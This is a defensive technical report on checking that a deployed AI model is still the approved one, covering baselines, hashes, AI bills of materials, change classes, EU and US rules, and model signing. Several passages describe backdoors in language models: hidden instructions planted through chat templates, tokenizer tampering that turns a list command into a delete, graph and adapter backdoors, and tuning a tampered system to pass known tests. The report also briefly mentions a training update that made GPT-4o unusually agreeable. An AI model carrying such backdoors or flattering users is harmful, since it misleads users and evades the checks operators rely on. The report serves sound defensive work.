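# Security assurance for AI systems in production: checking that a deployed model is the one that was approved

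## What it means for a running model to be the approved one

Organisations usually test an AI model, look into where it came from, and approve it before customers or staff use it. Security assurance in production means checking that the system now giving the answers is still the one they approved. This is harder than for ordinary software, because quite different systems can run under one model name.

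Suppose a bank approves a language model in March to answer customers' questions about fees and disputed payments. By June, an engineer has upgraded the software that runs the model, the hosting company has compressed the model to save memory, and a product manager has reworded its standing instructions. The dashboard still shows the same name, and nobody has repeated the tests. The bank will find little help in US regulation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the national bank regulator and two sister agencies, discusses validating and monitoring models but excludes generative and agentic AI.

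Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any claim about an approved model into two assertions: that somebody evaluated a particular configuration and found that it behaved well, and that people who use the model's name today reach that same configuration. They call a name stable over a given context (a period, a region, a group of users) if it always leads to the same configuration within that context. If the name is not stable, a bank that relies on an evaluation from March cannot tell whether the finding applies to the system it uses in June, though the finding may still be true of the March system.

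### The parts that determine an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A token's logprob is the logarithm of its probability. A change in a logprob that is too small to notice can make the software pick a different token and change the rest of the answer.

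The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model learned in training and that determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, changes them. A provider can do this without renaming the model. In April 2025 an OpenAI training update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company rolled it back within four days. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, the label remained GPT-4o throughout. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the research organisation RAND, lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the consequences of altered or stolen weights.

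Adapters are small files of extra weights that a team merges into a base model to specialise it. Replacing an adapter changes the model's behaviour without changing the base model's name or files. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), users often deploy them after only a quick sanity check.

The tokenizer translates text into token numbers and back again. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, research from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed the text attached to a single token. A model's command to list the files in a directory then reached the computer as a command to delete one. Neither the weights nor the model's prediction had changed.

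A chat template is a short program that arranges instructions and messages into the format the model learned in training. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. When the phrase was present, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without it, accuracy did not measurably fall. Hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a secret condition (the trigger) is called a backdoor. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models.

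Some file formats also store the computation graph, the sequence of mathematical operations that turns input into output. *ShadowLogic* demonstrated a backdoor in the graph with minimal changes to the weights, so comparing the weights alone could easily miss it.

Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) observes that this produces a new file, which usually keeps the old name. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) measured the effect on one 7-billion-parameter model with 500 prompts. Compared with a 32-bit reference, a 16-bit format changed the most probable next token on 0.6% of prompts, and 8-bit weights changed it on 4.4%. Developers typically publish only the full-precision weights, so the compressed file that a company downloads was often made by a third party.

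The inference engine, the software that loads the weights and runs them, also affects how a model behaves. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept weights, prompts, settings and hardware constant and changed only the engine. One model's score on a set of school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points, and its vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9. Much of the widest gap came from two defaults in the Ollama engine, which added a start marker to the prompt and penalised repeated words. Correcting the first raised the score by 7.35 points, and correcting the second raised it by 11.67. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a smaller change, swapping one internal routine within a single engine, altered the text on 39 to 55% of prompts.

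Hardware can affect a model's outputs because different chips run different low-level routines, which round numbers differently. A cloud operator can move a workload to another type of processor without changing the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists processor choice, drivers and compiler optimisations among the changes that can affect outputs.

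Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature zero it takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures give less likely tokens more of a chance. A request, a configuration file or an engine default can set the temperature. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested a method for putting error guarantees on a model's answers. A different temperature in deployment undermined the guarantees of several models, even with the quantisation fixed.

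The system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message. Anyone who can edit it can change the assistant's behaviour in a minute. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on wrongly modified system prompts three times in 2025.

Finally, routing decides which model receives a request. OpenAI regularly changes which model the name "chat-latest" points to, and its *Changelog* (2026) records updates on 7 October and 24 November. The hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Routing can also depend on what the customer asks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes safety classifiers, small models that check for dangerous requests, which pass some biology questions from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers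 who call the models from their own software instead receive a refusal as a normal response and can arrange a retry on another model.

Many deployments also include search indexes, tools and content filters. An approval needs to cover roughly the whole deployment recipe, from the revision of the weights to the program that calls the model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of getting small open models to do real coding work, ends up treating that whole recipe as the unit of compatibility.

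### Identity, equivalence and soundness

Someone who asks "Is this still the approved model?" may be asking about identity (whether the running components are the recorded ones), equivalence (whether the system behaves as it did when approved), or soundness (whether the model deserved approval in the first place).

A deployed file is, for all practical purposes, the same as the approved file if their hashes match. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A digital signature links the hashes to a person or company. The signer applies a private key to the hashes, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this signer vouched for exactly these files.

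Matching files do not guarantee matching behaviour. In experiments by Pape and colleagues, one model scored 78.47% on the reference software and 61.87% on Ollama with the same weights, so a bank that hashed only its weights would have missed the difference. Recording every component makes the check more reliable, but it still does not guarantee the same behaviour. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that two server instances with the same build and configuration can answer some questions differently. Somebody therefore has to decide how much two deployments can differ and still count as equivalent.

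Similar behaviour does not establish that a running model is the approved one. A backdoored chat template behaves like the original on any test set that lacks the trigger. Even without an attacker, an overall score can hide many changes on individual questions. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, one build of a 9-billion-parameter model showed a net change of 114 questions but did worse on 527.

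Soundness can fail even when every other check passes. Suppose somebody planted a backdoor in the supplier's model by poisoning its training data before release. The supplier, unaware, signs the finished model, and the bank verifies the signature and records the hashes. In June the hashes match and the answers look the same as they did in March, but the model has had the backdoor all along. *Modelstamp* (2026), which describes a tool for checking model files before a computer loads them, warns that a pass is no evidence that a file is benign or safe to run. Conversely, a security patch to the inference software fails a strict identity check, though the bank is probably better off with the patch.

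### What can be seen in each situation

How much the bank can check depends on who runs the model. The bank may host the model itself or pay a provider to host an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Or it may send requests through an API to a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private.

| Part | Self-hosted | Open-weight model at a provider | Closed model through an API |
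|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, adapters, tokenizer, template, graph | The organisation can hash its own files | It can hash the published files, but not the copy the provider loaded | Hidden |
| Quantisation | Visible in the files | Known only if the provider discloses it | Hidden |
| Inference software and hardware | Visible | Mostly hidden | Hidden |
| System prompt | Visible | Own text visible, provider's additions hidden | Own text visible, provider's additions hidden |
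| Sampling settings | Visible, including engine defaults | Values sent are visible, defaults may not be | Some models refuse custom values |
| Routing | Own rules and logs | Sometimes reported with the response | Internal routing hidden |
| Logprobs | Available from most engines | Available from some providers | Often unavailable |

Names mislead most in the middle column. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims about a model's family ("a Qwen model"), its named variant and its exact released weights. Only the last kind requires evidence about the weights themselves. Catalogues often blur these levels. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) sent identical prompts to one open-weight model through two serving routes, at settings meant to remove randomness, and the two verdicts matched in 217 of 279 cases. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity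 in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran a DeepSeek model at two providers on tasks with a planted item to find. The model missed the item in 61% of runs at one provider and 42% at the other. Neither result shows that a provider cheated. *DiFR* (2025), which audited several hosts of one Llama model, notes that such differences can come from heavy quantisation or from something as harmless as a different chat template.

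With a closed model, the bank depends largely on what the developer states. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID never change, but says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, with minor effects on behaviour. Earlier Claude models also have aliases, shorter names that move to the newest snapshot and carry no such promise. OpenAI used to return a "system fingerprint" with each response to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times per model name over two months, and four dated snapshots that were supposed to be fixed each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. This variation makes the field useless as an identity check, though it does not prove that any weights changed, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the value encodes.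 OpenAI has since deprecated the field. Its GPT-6 Astra also offers neither logprobs nor custom temperatures, which rules out some outside tests.

### Accident, economy and attack

The reason for a change affects which check will find it. Accidental changes are common, and although nobody hides them, they can go unnoticed. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks in 2025. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their handling of images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A customer who had approved either model on 23 September had approved the faulty version, and the fix then changed the system without changing its name.

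A provider that saves money by serving a cheaper variant has a reason not to disclose it. The clearest evidence of model substitution comes from an audit of "shadow APIs", resellers at the fringe of the market that do not document where their answers come from. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45.83% of 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a particular model) failed a test of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, a Gemini model scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a lower score shows that the endpoint does not reproduce the official one but does not identify the model behind it, and that even a match with another model does not establish intent.

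Deliberate tampering is harder to detect than an accidental change because the person responsible can plan around the check. Somebody who knows the test questions can tune a changed system to answer them as before, and Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no test based on questions alone can defeat an adversary who has done this. Repeated questioning is a reasonable defence against accidents, but the bank needs evidence about the components themselves to defend against an attacker.

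### Reading a detector's scores

A behavioural check gives a score instead of a yes or no, and whoever runs it picks the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of real changes that set off the alarm. The false positive rate is the share of unchanged systems that set it off. Lowering the threshold increases both rates.

Even a low false positive rate can overwhelm a team with false alarms. A check that runs every hour runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% rate produces about 88 false alarms. If the model changes four times that year and the check detects every change, about one alarm in 23 is real.

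AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen changed system scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Because AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 may still catch few changes at a false positive rate the bank can accept. A buyer should ask for the detection rate at that false positive rate.

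## Recording what was approved and which changes reopen the approval

To check in June that it is still running the model it approved in March, the bank needs a detailed record from March, called the approved baseline. In a practitioner's blog post, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, says that most organisations cannot count the models they have in live use without calling three teams and opening five spreadsheets. The claim is not based on a survey, but a team in that position has nothing to compare a running model with.

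### What goes into the baseline

The team first computes a hash for every file that the inference engine loads: the weights, any adapters, the tokenizer, the chat template and the configuration files. Separate hashes show which file changed, while a single hash over the whole folder would show only that something had changed. A complete list of file names and hashes also reveals any added files.

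For each file, the team records the repository, the exact revision and the download date. If the publisher signed the files, the team also records the signer and the public key used to verify the signature, because anyone can produce a valid signature with their own key.

If somebody quantised the model or merged an adapter into it, the record needs to include the tool, its version, the command, any sample text used to set the rounding, and the file hashes before and after the change. Without these, the bank cannot link the file on its server to the one the publisher released. Third parties who publish quantised models often leave these details out.

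The software entry covers the inference engine, the container image (the packaged software environment that the server runs), the graphics driver and the type of processor. The record needs exact version numbers because changing the engine alone can change a model's scores. The team should also record every setting in use, including engine defaults it didn't set.

The team should store the full text of the system prompt, because somebody could edit the text without changing its version number. ISACA's post counts anything that can change the output as part of the model, including search indexes and the code that wraps the model. The bank should therefore also record the version of its document index, the tools the model can call and the thresholds of its content filters.

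A test score is hard to interpret later unless the team knows how much it varies on an unchanged system. Suppose the bank runs a 500-question test ten times across two servers and gets an average of 91.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, 95% of single repeat runs on an unchanged system should fall within 2.26 × 0.6 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 1.4 points, of that average (2.26 is the multiplier for ten runs). Averaging five new runs narrows the margin to 2.26 × 0.6 × √(1/5 + 1/10), or about 0.7 points. A score of 90.1% in June would therefore be a warning if it were the average of five runs, but not if it came from a single run. The team should also keep the result for each question, because gains on some questions can hide losses on others.

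Reference outputs are the model's complete answers to a fixed set of prompts, with logprobs where the engine or provider returns them. The team must collect them at the time of approval, because nobody outside the provider can query the old model once it has been replaced. If the provider doesn't return logprobs, the team can ask each prompt many times and keep all the answers. Few people should have access to the prompts.

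Finally, the record needs an approver, a permitted use and an expiry date. For models that touch customers or money, ISACA's post calls for approval by a named person instead of a shared mailbox. The expiry date requires a new review even if no check has raised an alarm, and by then researchers may have found attacks that nobody tested for in March.

Here is a short baseline for a model that the bank hosts itself. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

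| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Customers' questions about fees and disputed payments; no access to accounts |
| Source and signer | Publisher's repository, revision 4e1b…, downloaded 2 March 2026; signed with the publisher's release key |
| Files (SHA-256 hashes) | Weights part 1: 9f2c…; weights part 2: 07bd…; tokenizer: c35a…; chat template: 61e8…; configuration: b240…; no adapters |
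| Conversion | 16-bit to 8-bit weights by the bank's platform team; tool version, command, sample text and input hashes stored |
| Software and hardware | Engine 0.14.2; container image d7f3…; driver version and processor type stored |
| System prompt | Version 7, full text stored, hash 5ac9… |
| Settings | Temperature 0; repetition penalty off; one start marker; at most 600 tokens per answer |
| Around the model | Document index of 27 February; content filter 2.1; no tools |
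| Test results | 500 banking questions, 10 runs on two servers: average 91.2%, standard deviation 0.6; 300 harmful requests: 297 to 299 refused |
| Reference outputs | 200 prompts with full answers and logprobs, access limited to two people |
| Approval | Head of model risk, by name, 16 March 2026; expires 30 September 2026 |

The bank should sign this record and store it where the people who deploy the model cannot edit it. Otherwise an intruder, or an engineer in a hurry, could replace a file and its recorded hash together.

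With a hosted open-weight model, the bank can record the hashes of the published files, but it has to write "provider's statement" or "not disclosed" for the copy on the provider's machines. Writing "not disclosed" is better than leaving a blank, because it shows a later reader that somebody asked. With a closed model, the file entries are only a model ID, the endpoint, the region and a copy of the provider's documentation saved on the day of approval. The bank then has to rely mostly on test results and reference outputs, so it should collect more of them.

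### What an AI bill of materials adds

Some of this information may arrive with the model in an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of a model's components, data sources, licences and hashes. The idea comes from the software bill of materials, which lists the packages inside a program so that a company can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and later gained fields for AI. CycloneDX can list a dataset as a component with its own hashes and links, and SPDX can describe one as a file or package with a licence and a checksum.

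*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) criticises both formats for linking components weakly. A file may list a dataset and a set of weights without any verifiable statement that this dataset produced those weights. Both formats also describe a fixed list of components, so neither can show whether a running system still matches the list. Safronov and colleagues are comparing the formats with their own proposal, but the limitation of a fixed list applies to any inventory.

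An AIBOM usually describes a model as released, so details specific to the bank's deployment belong in the baseline, including the system prompt, repeated test scores, stored answers and approver. The bank can attach the supplier's AIBOM to the baseline and note the AIBOM's serial number.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measured how much information such files contain in practice. The study took a snapshot of 2,942,466 public model records on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and ran each one through a generator from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The generator reads the repository's metadata and its model card, the page on which a publisher describes the model, and writes a CycloneDX file. It also scores the file out of 100 according to how many expected fields it contains.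 The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

| Field | Share of the 97,940 AIBOMs that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
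| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use; ethical considerations; information about training | 0% |

A buyer should read an AIBOM instead of relying on its score. For example, almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

Intended use is absent from all 97,940 files, probably more because of what the generator extracts than because of what publishers wrote, since publishers do describe intended use in model cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may have affected which fields appear. Publishers' habits also matter. Among models with both a linked paper and declared datasets, 49.04% of the AIBOMs listed technical limitations, compared with 7.16% among models with neither.

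The fields in the study do not include a hash of the weights, so a high score would not help the bank verify a file's identity. A high score also does not mean that the file came from the original developer, since many of the 269 models that shared the top score were redistributed or quantised copies.

### Records signed during training

An AIBOM written from a model card is only as reliable as the card. The publisher may have left out a training step, by accident or on purpose, and a tool that reads the card afterwards cannot detect the omission. Two projects try to solve this by recording the steps as they happen.

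*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that trains the model itself and acts as a neutral observer. An engineer uploads a dataset, a base model and settings but cannot run code on the machine. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the inputs, settings, software environment and outputs. It then hashes all the files, links them in a signed statement and issues a signed AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in CycloneDX format. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check a model or dataset against the AIBOM.

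A training run of 100 passes over the data took 231 seconds on average, and producing the AIBOM added 0.38 seconds. The tests used small models on a single consumer graphics card, so the timings are weak evidence of how long it takes to hash the files of a large language model.

The platform supports only TensorFlow, and only for classification and regression tasks, so the bank could not use it to fine-tune its chatbot. The bank would also have to trust whoever runs the platform and guards its signing key. The platform would accept a poisoned dataset in a valid format and record its hash. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and do not intend it for production use. Its AIBOM covers training but not deployment.

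TAIBOM covers more of the model's life. It defines signed, versioned records for datasets, training code, weights, configuration and inference code, and each record links to the records it derives from. If a dataset turns out to be bad, the bank can follow the links to every model trained on it. It can also use them to find the systems affected by a flaw in a software library. Safronov and colleagues support the design with four worked use cases but report no measurements. They leave open how to withdraw trust from a component that later proves compromised, and how to sign datasets of many petabytes.

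AIBoMGen stores its hashes and signatures in an ordinary CycloneDX file, which weakens the case that existing formats are the main obstacle. Its AIBOM is more credible than one written from a model card because an independent system monitored the training. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier who produced the AIBOM, when they produced it, and whose key signed it.

### Sorting changes into three classes

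Once the bank has a baseline, it needs a rule for handling changes from it. If every change required a new approval, engineers would put off security patches or stop reporting them, but without any new approvals the system would soon differ too much from the one approved in March for that approval to mean much.

A change that cannot alter the model's answers only needs to be logged. The bank repeats the tests if a change can alter answers but does not affect what the model has learned, its purpose, what it can access or its safeguards. A change to any of those needs a new approval, as does a failed retest or a difference that nobody can explain.

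| Change | Usual class | When the class differs |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Retest if it touches the inference engine, driver or processor | Log only if it touches something outside the path of an answer, such as the dashboard |
| New quantisation | Retest, question by question | New approval if nobody can document the conversion |
| Edited system prompt | Retest | New approval if the edit adds a task or tool, or removes a restriction |
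| Fine-tune | New approval | Retest if the approver agreed in advance to this kind of retraining, with limits |
| Provider retires the version | New approval of the successor | None |

Teams are most likely to misjudge software patches, because patching is routine maintenance for most of the bank's software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that even a small change inside the inference engine can alter the text of many answers. Most of the differences may be harmless rewording, and a retest can check whether they are. An urgent security patch should go live before the retest, which should then be finished within a day or two, because a known vulnerability is usually a worse risk than a small shift in wording.

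Quantisation requires a retest because it is meant to preserve what the model has learned but does so imperfectly. The team should compare the new results with the baseline question by question as well as on average.

Even a small edit to the system prompt should be retested. For a spelling correction, it may be enough to rerun the stored prompts and a short safety test. A new sentence that lets the assistant promise refunds should reopen the approval, because it changes what the system is for in a way the approver did not consider.

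Fine-tuning is different because the model learns something new. Further training can change behaviour that the bank's March tests don't cover, since those tests check only what somebody thought to include at the time. Even when the bank trains on its own data, it should treat the result as a new model with its own baseline.

When the bank retests, it should compare the results with the original March baseline as well as with the latest amendment. If five successive changes each lower the score by 0.6 points, each stays within the 0.7-point margin relative to the previous version, but the final model scores 3 points lower than the one the bank approved.

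The log should also list the systems that use the model's output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's supplier recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. The alarm system now receives ratings with a different meaning, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. In such a case, the bank would need to retest both systems.

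### Dated versions and retirement

An API customer can prevent some changes by requesting a dated version of a model, often called a snapshot, instead of a name that the provider reassigns to the newest model. Which changes this prevents depends on the provider. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but the promise doesn't cover the software around them. A bank that specifies the exact ID therefore has a written commitment about one part of its baseline, but it can't inspect the weights to verify it.

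The configuration fingerprints of OpenAI's dated snapshots varied often, so the bank should check other providers' dated model names just as carefully. It should look for a sentence in the documentation that states what stays fixed, and save a dated copy of the page. Without such a sentence, the date in the name doesn't guarantee that anything stays fixed.

Providers also eventually retire dated versions. If a customer has not switched to another model by then, its requests may fail. Some cloud services can instead move a deployment to a successor automatically, which keeps the chatbot running but on a model that the bank has not approved. The bank should find out which setting its account uses.

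A retirement notice should start a new approval on the day it arrives. The team runs the old version and its successor on the same questions and collects reference outputs from both before the old version is retired. The system prompt may need changes, because wording that worked for one model can work badly for another. If the bank has not finished the new approval by the retirement date, it should send customers to human staff or to another model it has already approved.

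A bank that buys a finished product may never see the model developer's notice of a change, because the vendor holds the account with the developer. The vendor can also replace the model without changing the product's name. The contract should require the vendor to name the exact model version and give notice before changing it.

### How regulators define a material change

The bank's three classes are internal policy, so a change that needs only a retest under them can still have legal consequences. The most detailed legal test is in the EU's AI Act, which places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The bank's fee chatbot is probably not high-risk, but a tool that ranks its job applicants is. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

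A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this applies even if the current user keeps using it. A company that makes such a change to someone else's system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. For example, a bank that bought a hiring tool and extended it to internal promotions could become the tool's provider.

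Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on what the provider wrote down at the start. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment. The definition also excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned. The same retraining could therefore be a substantial modification for one provider and routine for another with a broader plan. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broad to make the initial assessment.

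Several of the bank's five cases remain unclear under this test. Schnurr considers a hiring tool whose vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, and concludes that the answer depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update. Monthly retraining on fresh applications, or a lower cut-off for the shortlist, raises the same question. A patch can matter too. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as its examples of changes that may affect compliance.

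In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on which changes should reopen an approval. Schnurr proposes that they cover changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight, including revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, but the Commission may choose differently. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series.

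The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification in much the same way and offers a usable model for software updates. Draft Commission guidance on the Act includes questions about whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A security team could add those questions to its patch form now. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect, which supports limited retesting for limited changes.

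The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a similar way to approve changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The bank could use the same arrangement for retraining, with the approver setting the permitted data, the tests and the minimum scores before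 retraining starts.

Other official guidance gives the bank less help in deciding which changes need a new approval. The US banking agencies' 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, so it provides no test for whether a change to the chatbot is material. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations include change management in their monitoring plans but sets no threshold for a new review. The UK government's voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI (2025) is more specific. Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests, but they decide which updates are major.

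The baseline may also serve as legal evidence in the EU. High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier that relies on the exemption in 2028 may have to show that the system's design has not changed significantly since 2027, which will be difficult without a dated record of the files, settings and software it was running then.

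## Checking signatures and files before a model is loaded

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. As Nesbitt argues in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), it cannot show whether the file was the right one to begin with. If an intruder had already replaced a file on the download site in March, the bank would have recorded the hash of the intruder's file, and every later check would have passed. Model signing reduces this risk by tying the hashes to a named publisher.

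### Signing and verifying

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for model signatures in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works with any type of model file:

1. The signing software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder. It can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel.
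2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the manifest and signature in one separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, an open-source signing project, the software also records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends using one signature for a model's whole collection of files. This is because if a publisher signed each file separately, somebody could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid.

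To verify a model, the bank first checks that the signer is one it has decided to trust for that model. The software then validates the signature, recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares each with the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the whole model fails verification. The user has to specify the expected signer because Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the standard tool for this format, has no default. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to expect the identity granite.preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service. Somebody with a similar address could produce a valid signature, but it would fail the identity check.

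The bank should verify the files at three points. At download, it checks the publisher's signature and confirms that the revision is the one it intends to approve, because an old release with a known flaw may also have a valid signature.

The bank makes the second check when the model enters its internal registry of approved models. The files may have changed since the publisher signed them. In the baseline example, the platform team converted the weights from 16 to 8 bits, so the publisher's signature no longer covers them. The bank should sign a new manifest of the exact files it tested. This signature records which files the bank approved, but it does not show that the conversion was faithful.

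The last check runs on the server just before the inference engine reads the files. Its main drawback is the time it takes. If the server reads 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes 70 seconds, and hashing a one-terabyte model takes more than eight minutes. A team that starts extra servers whenever traffic rises will be tempted to skip the check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the graphics processor and rechecking only the parts that have changed.

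The engine must also load the same files that the software checked. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, a popular library for image and video models. The library made two download requests but ran its safety check only on the result of the first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that the gap between the requests was about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, long enough for somebody to change the repository.

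To avoid such gaps, the bank can download a fixed revision once, make the folder read-only, verify its contents, and load the model from it with the network connection off. The bank still needs to patch the library, because one variant of the attack also worked on a local folder.

### When the weights match but the template does not

Suppose that on 3 June a server is about to restart. The verification software compares its files with the manifest that the bank signed in March:

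| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the server | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights part 1 | 9f2c… | 9f2c… | Match |
| Weights part 2 | 07bd… | 07bd… | Match |
| Tokenizer | c35a… | c35a… | Match |
| Chat template | 61e8… | d94b… | **Mismatch** |
| Configuration | b240… | b240… | Match |

The signature is still valid because nobody has altered the manifest. But the check fails on the template's hash, so the server should refuse to start.

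If the manifest had listed only the two weight files, the check would have passed. The change to the template may be an engineer's harmless formatting fix, or it may be a backdoor of the kind Fogel and colleagues built without changing any weights. Reading the template might not show which it is, since their backdoor added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds. The manifest therefore needs to cover every file that can affect the model's answers, including any adapters.

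The check should also fail if the folder contains a file that the manifest does not list, because an engine may load an extra template or configuration file automatically. Most teams need a few exceptions. IBM's instructions, for example, exclude version-control data, which the engine never reads. Somebody should review the exceptions, because the check will not detect an intruder's changes to those files.

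Some settings are stored outside the model's folder. For example, an engineer can start some engines with an option that points to a different template. The approved template still matches its hash, but the engine doesn't use it. The bank can prevent this by putting the start-up options and system prompt in files and including those files in the manifest it signs.

### Choosing a key

The format supports several kinds of key, which fail in different ways if somebody steals them.

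| Method | What the signer needs | What the bank needs | If somebody steals the key or account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held key | A private key, kept secret for as long as it is in use | The matching public key, from a source it trusts | The thief can sign any file, and no public log shows it. The bank must stop trusting the key and recheck what it signed |
| Certificate chain | A private key and a certificate from an authority that vouches for it | The authority's root certificate | The thief can sign until the authority revokes the certificate and the bank's software acts on that |
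| Short-lived, identity-based key | A protected login account or automated pipeline | The expected identity and login service, and Sigstore's root certificates | The thief can sign in the owner's name. The log records each signature, but somebody has to notice it |

A signer who uses an identity-based key has no long-term private key to protect. According to Sigstore, the software creates a temporary key pair, and the signer logs in through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that login. The software signs the manifest, records the signature in the log with a timestamp and destroys the private key. The timestamp shows that the certificate was valid when the model was signed, so the bank can still verify the model years after the certificate expires.

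A stolen account defeats this arrangement for a while. Sigstore's *Threat Model* says Sigstore issues certificates to whoever controls the account, and that detection relies on monitoring the log. It recommends two-factor login for every account that signs, but Sigstore cannot check that an account uses it. After a theft, the bank needs its own list of blocked hashes, because the thief's signatures will keep passing verification.

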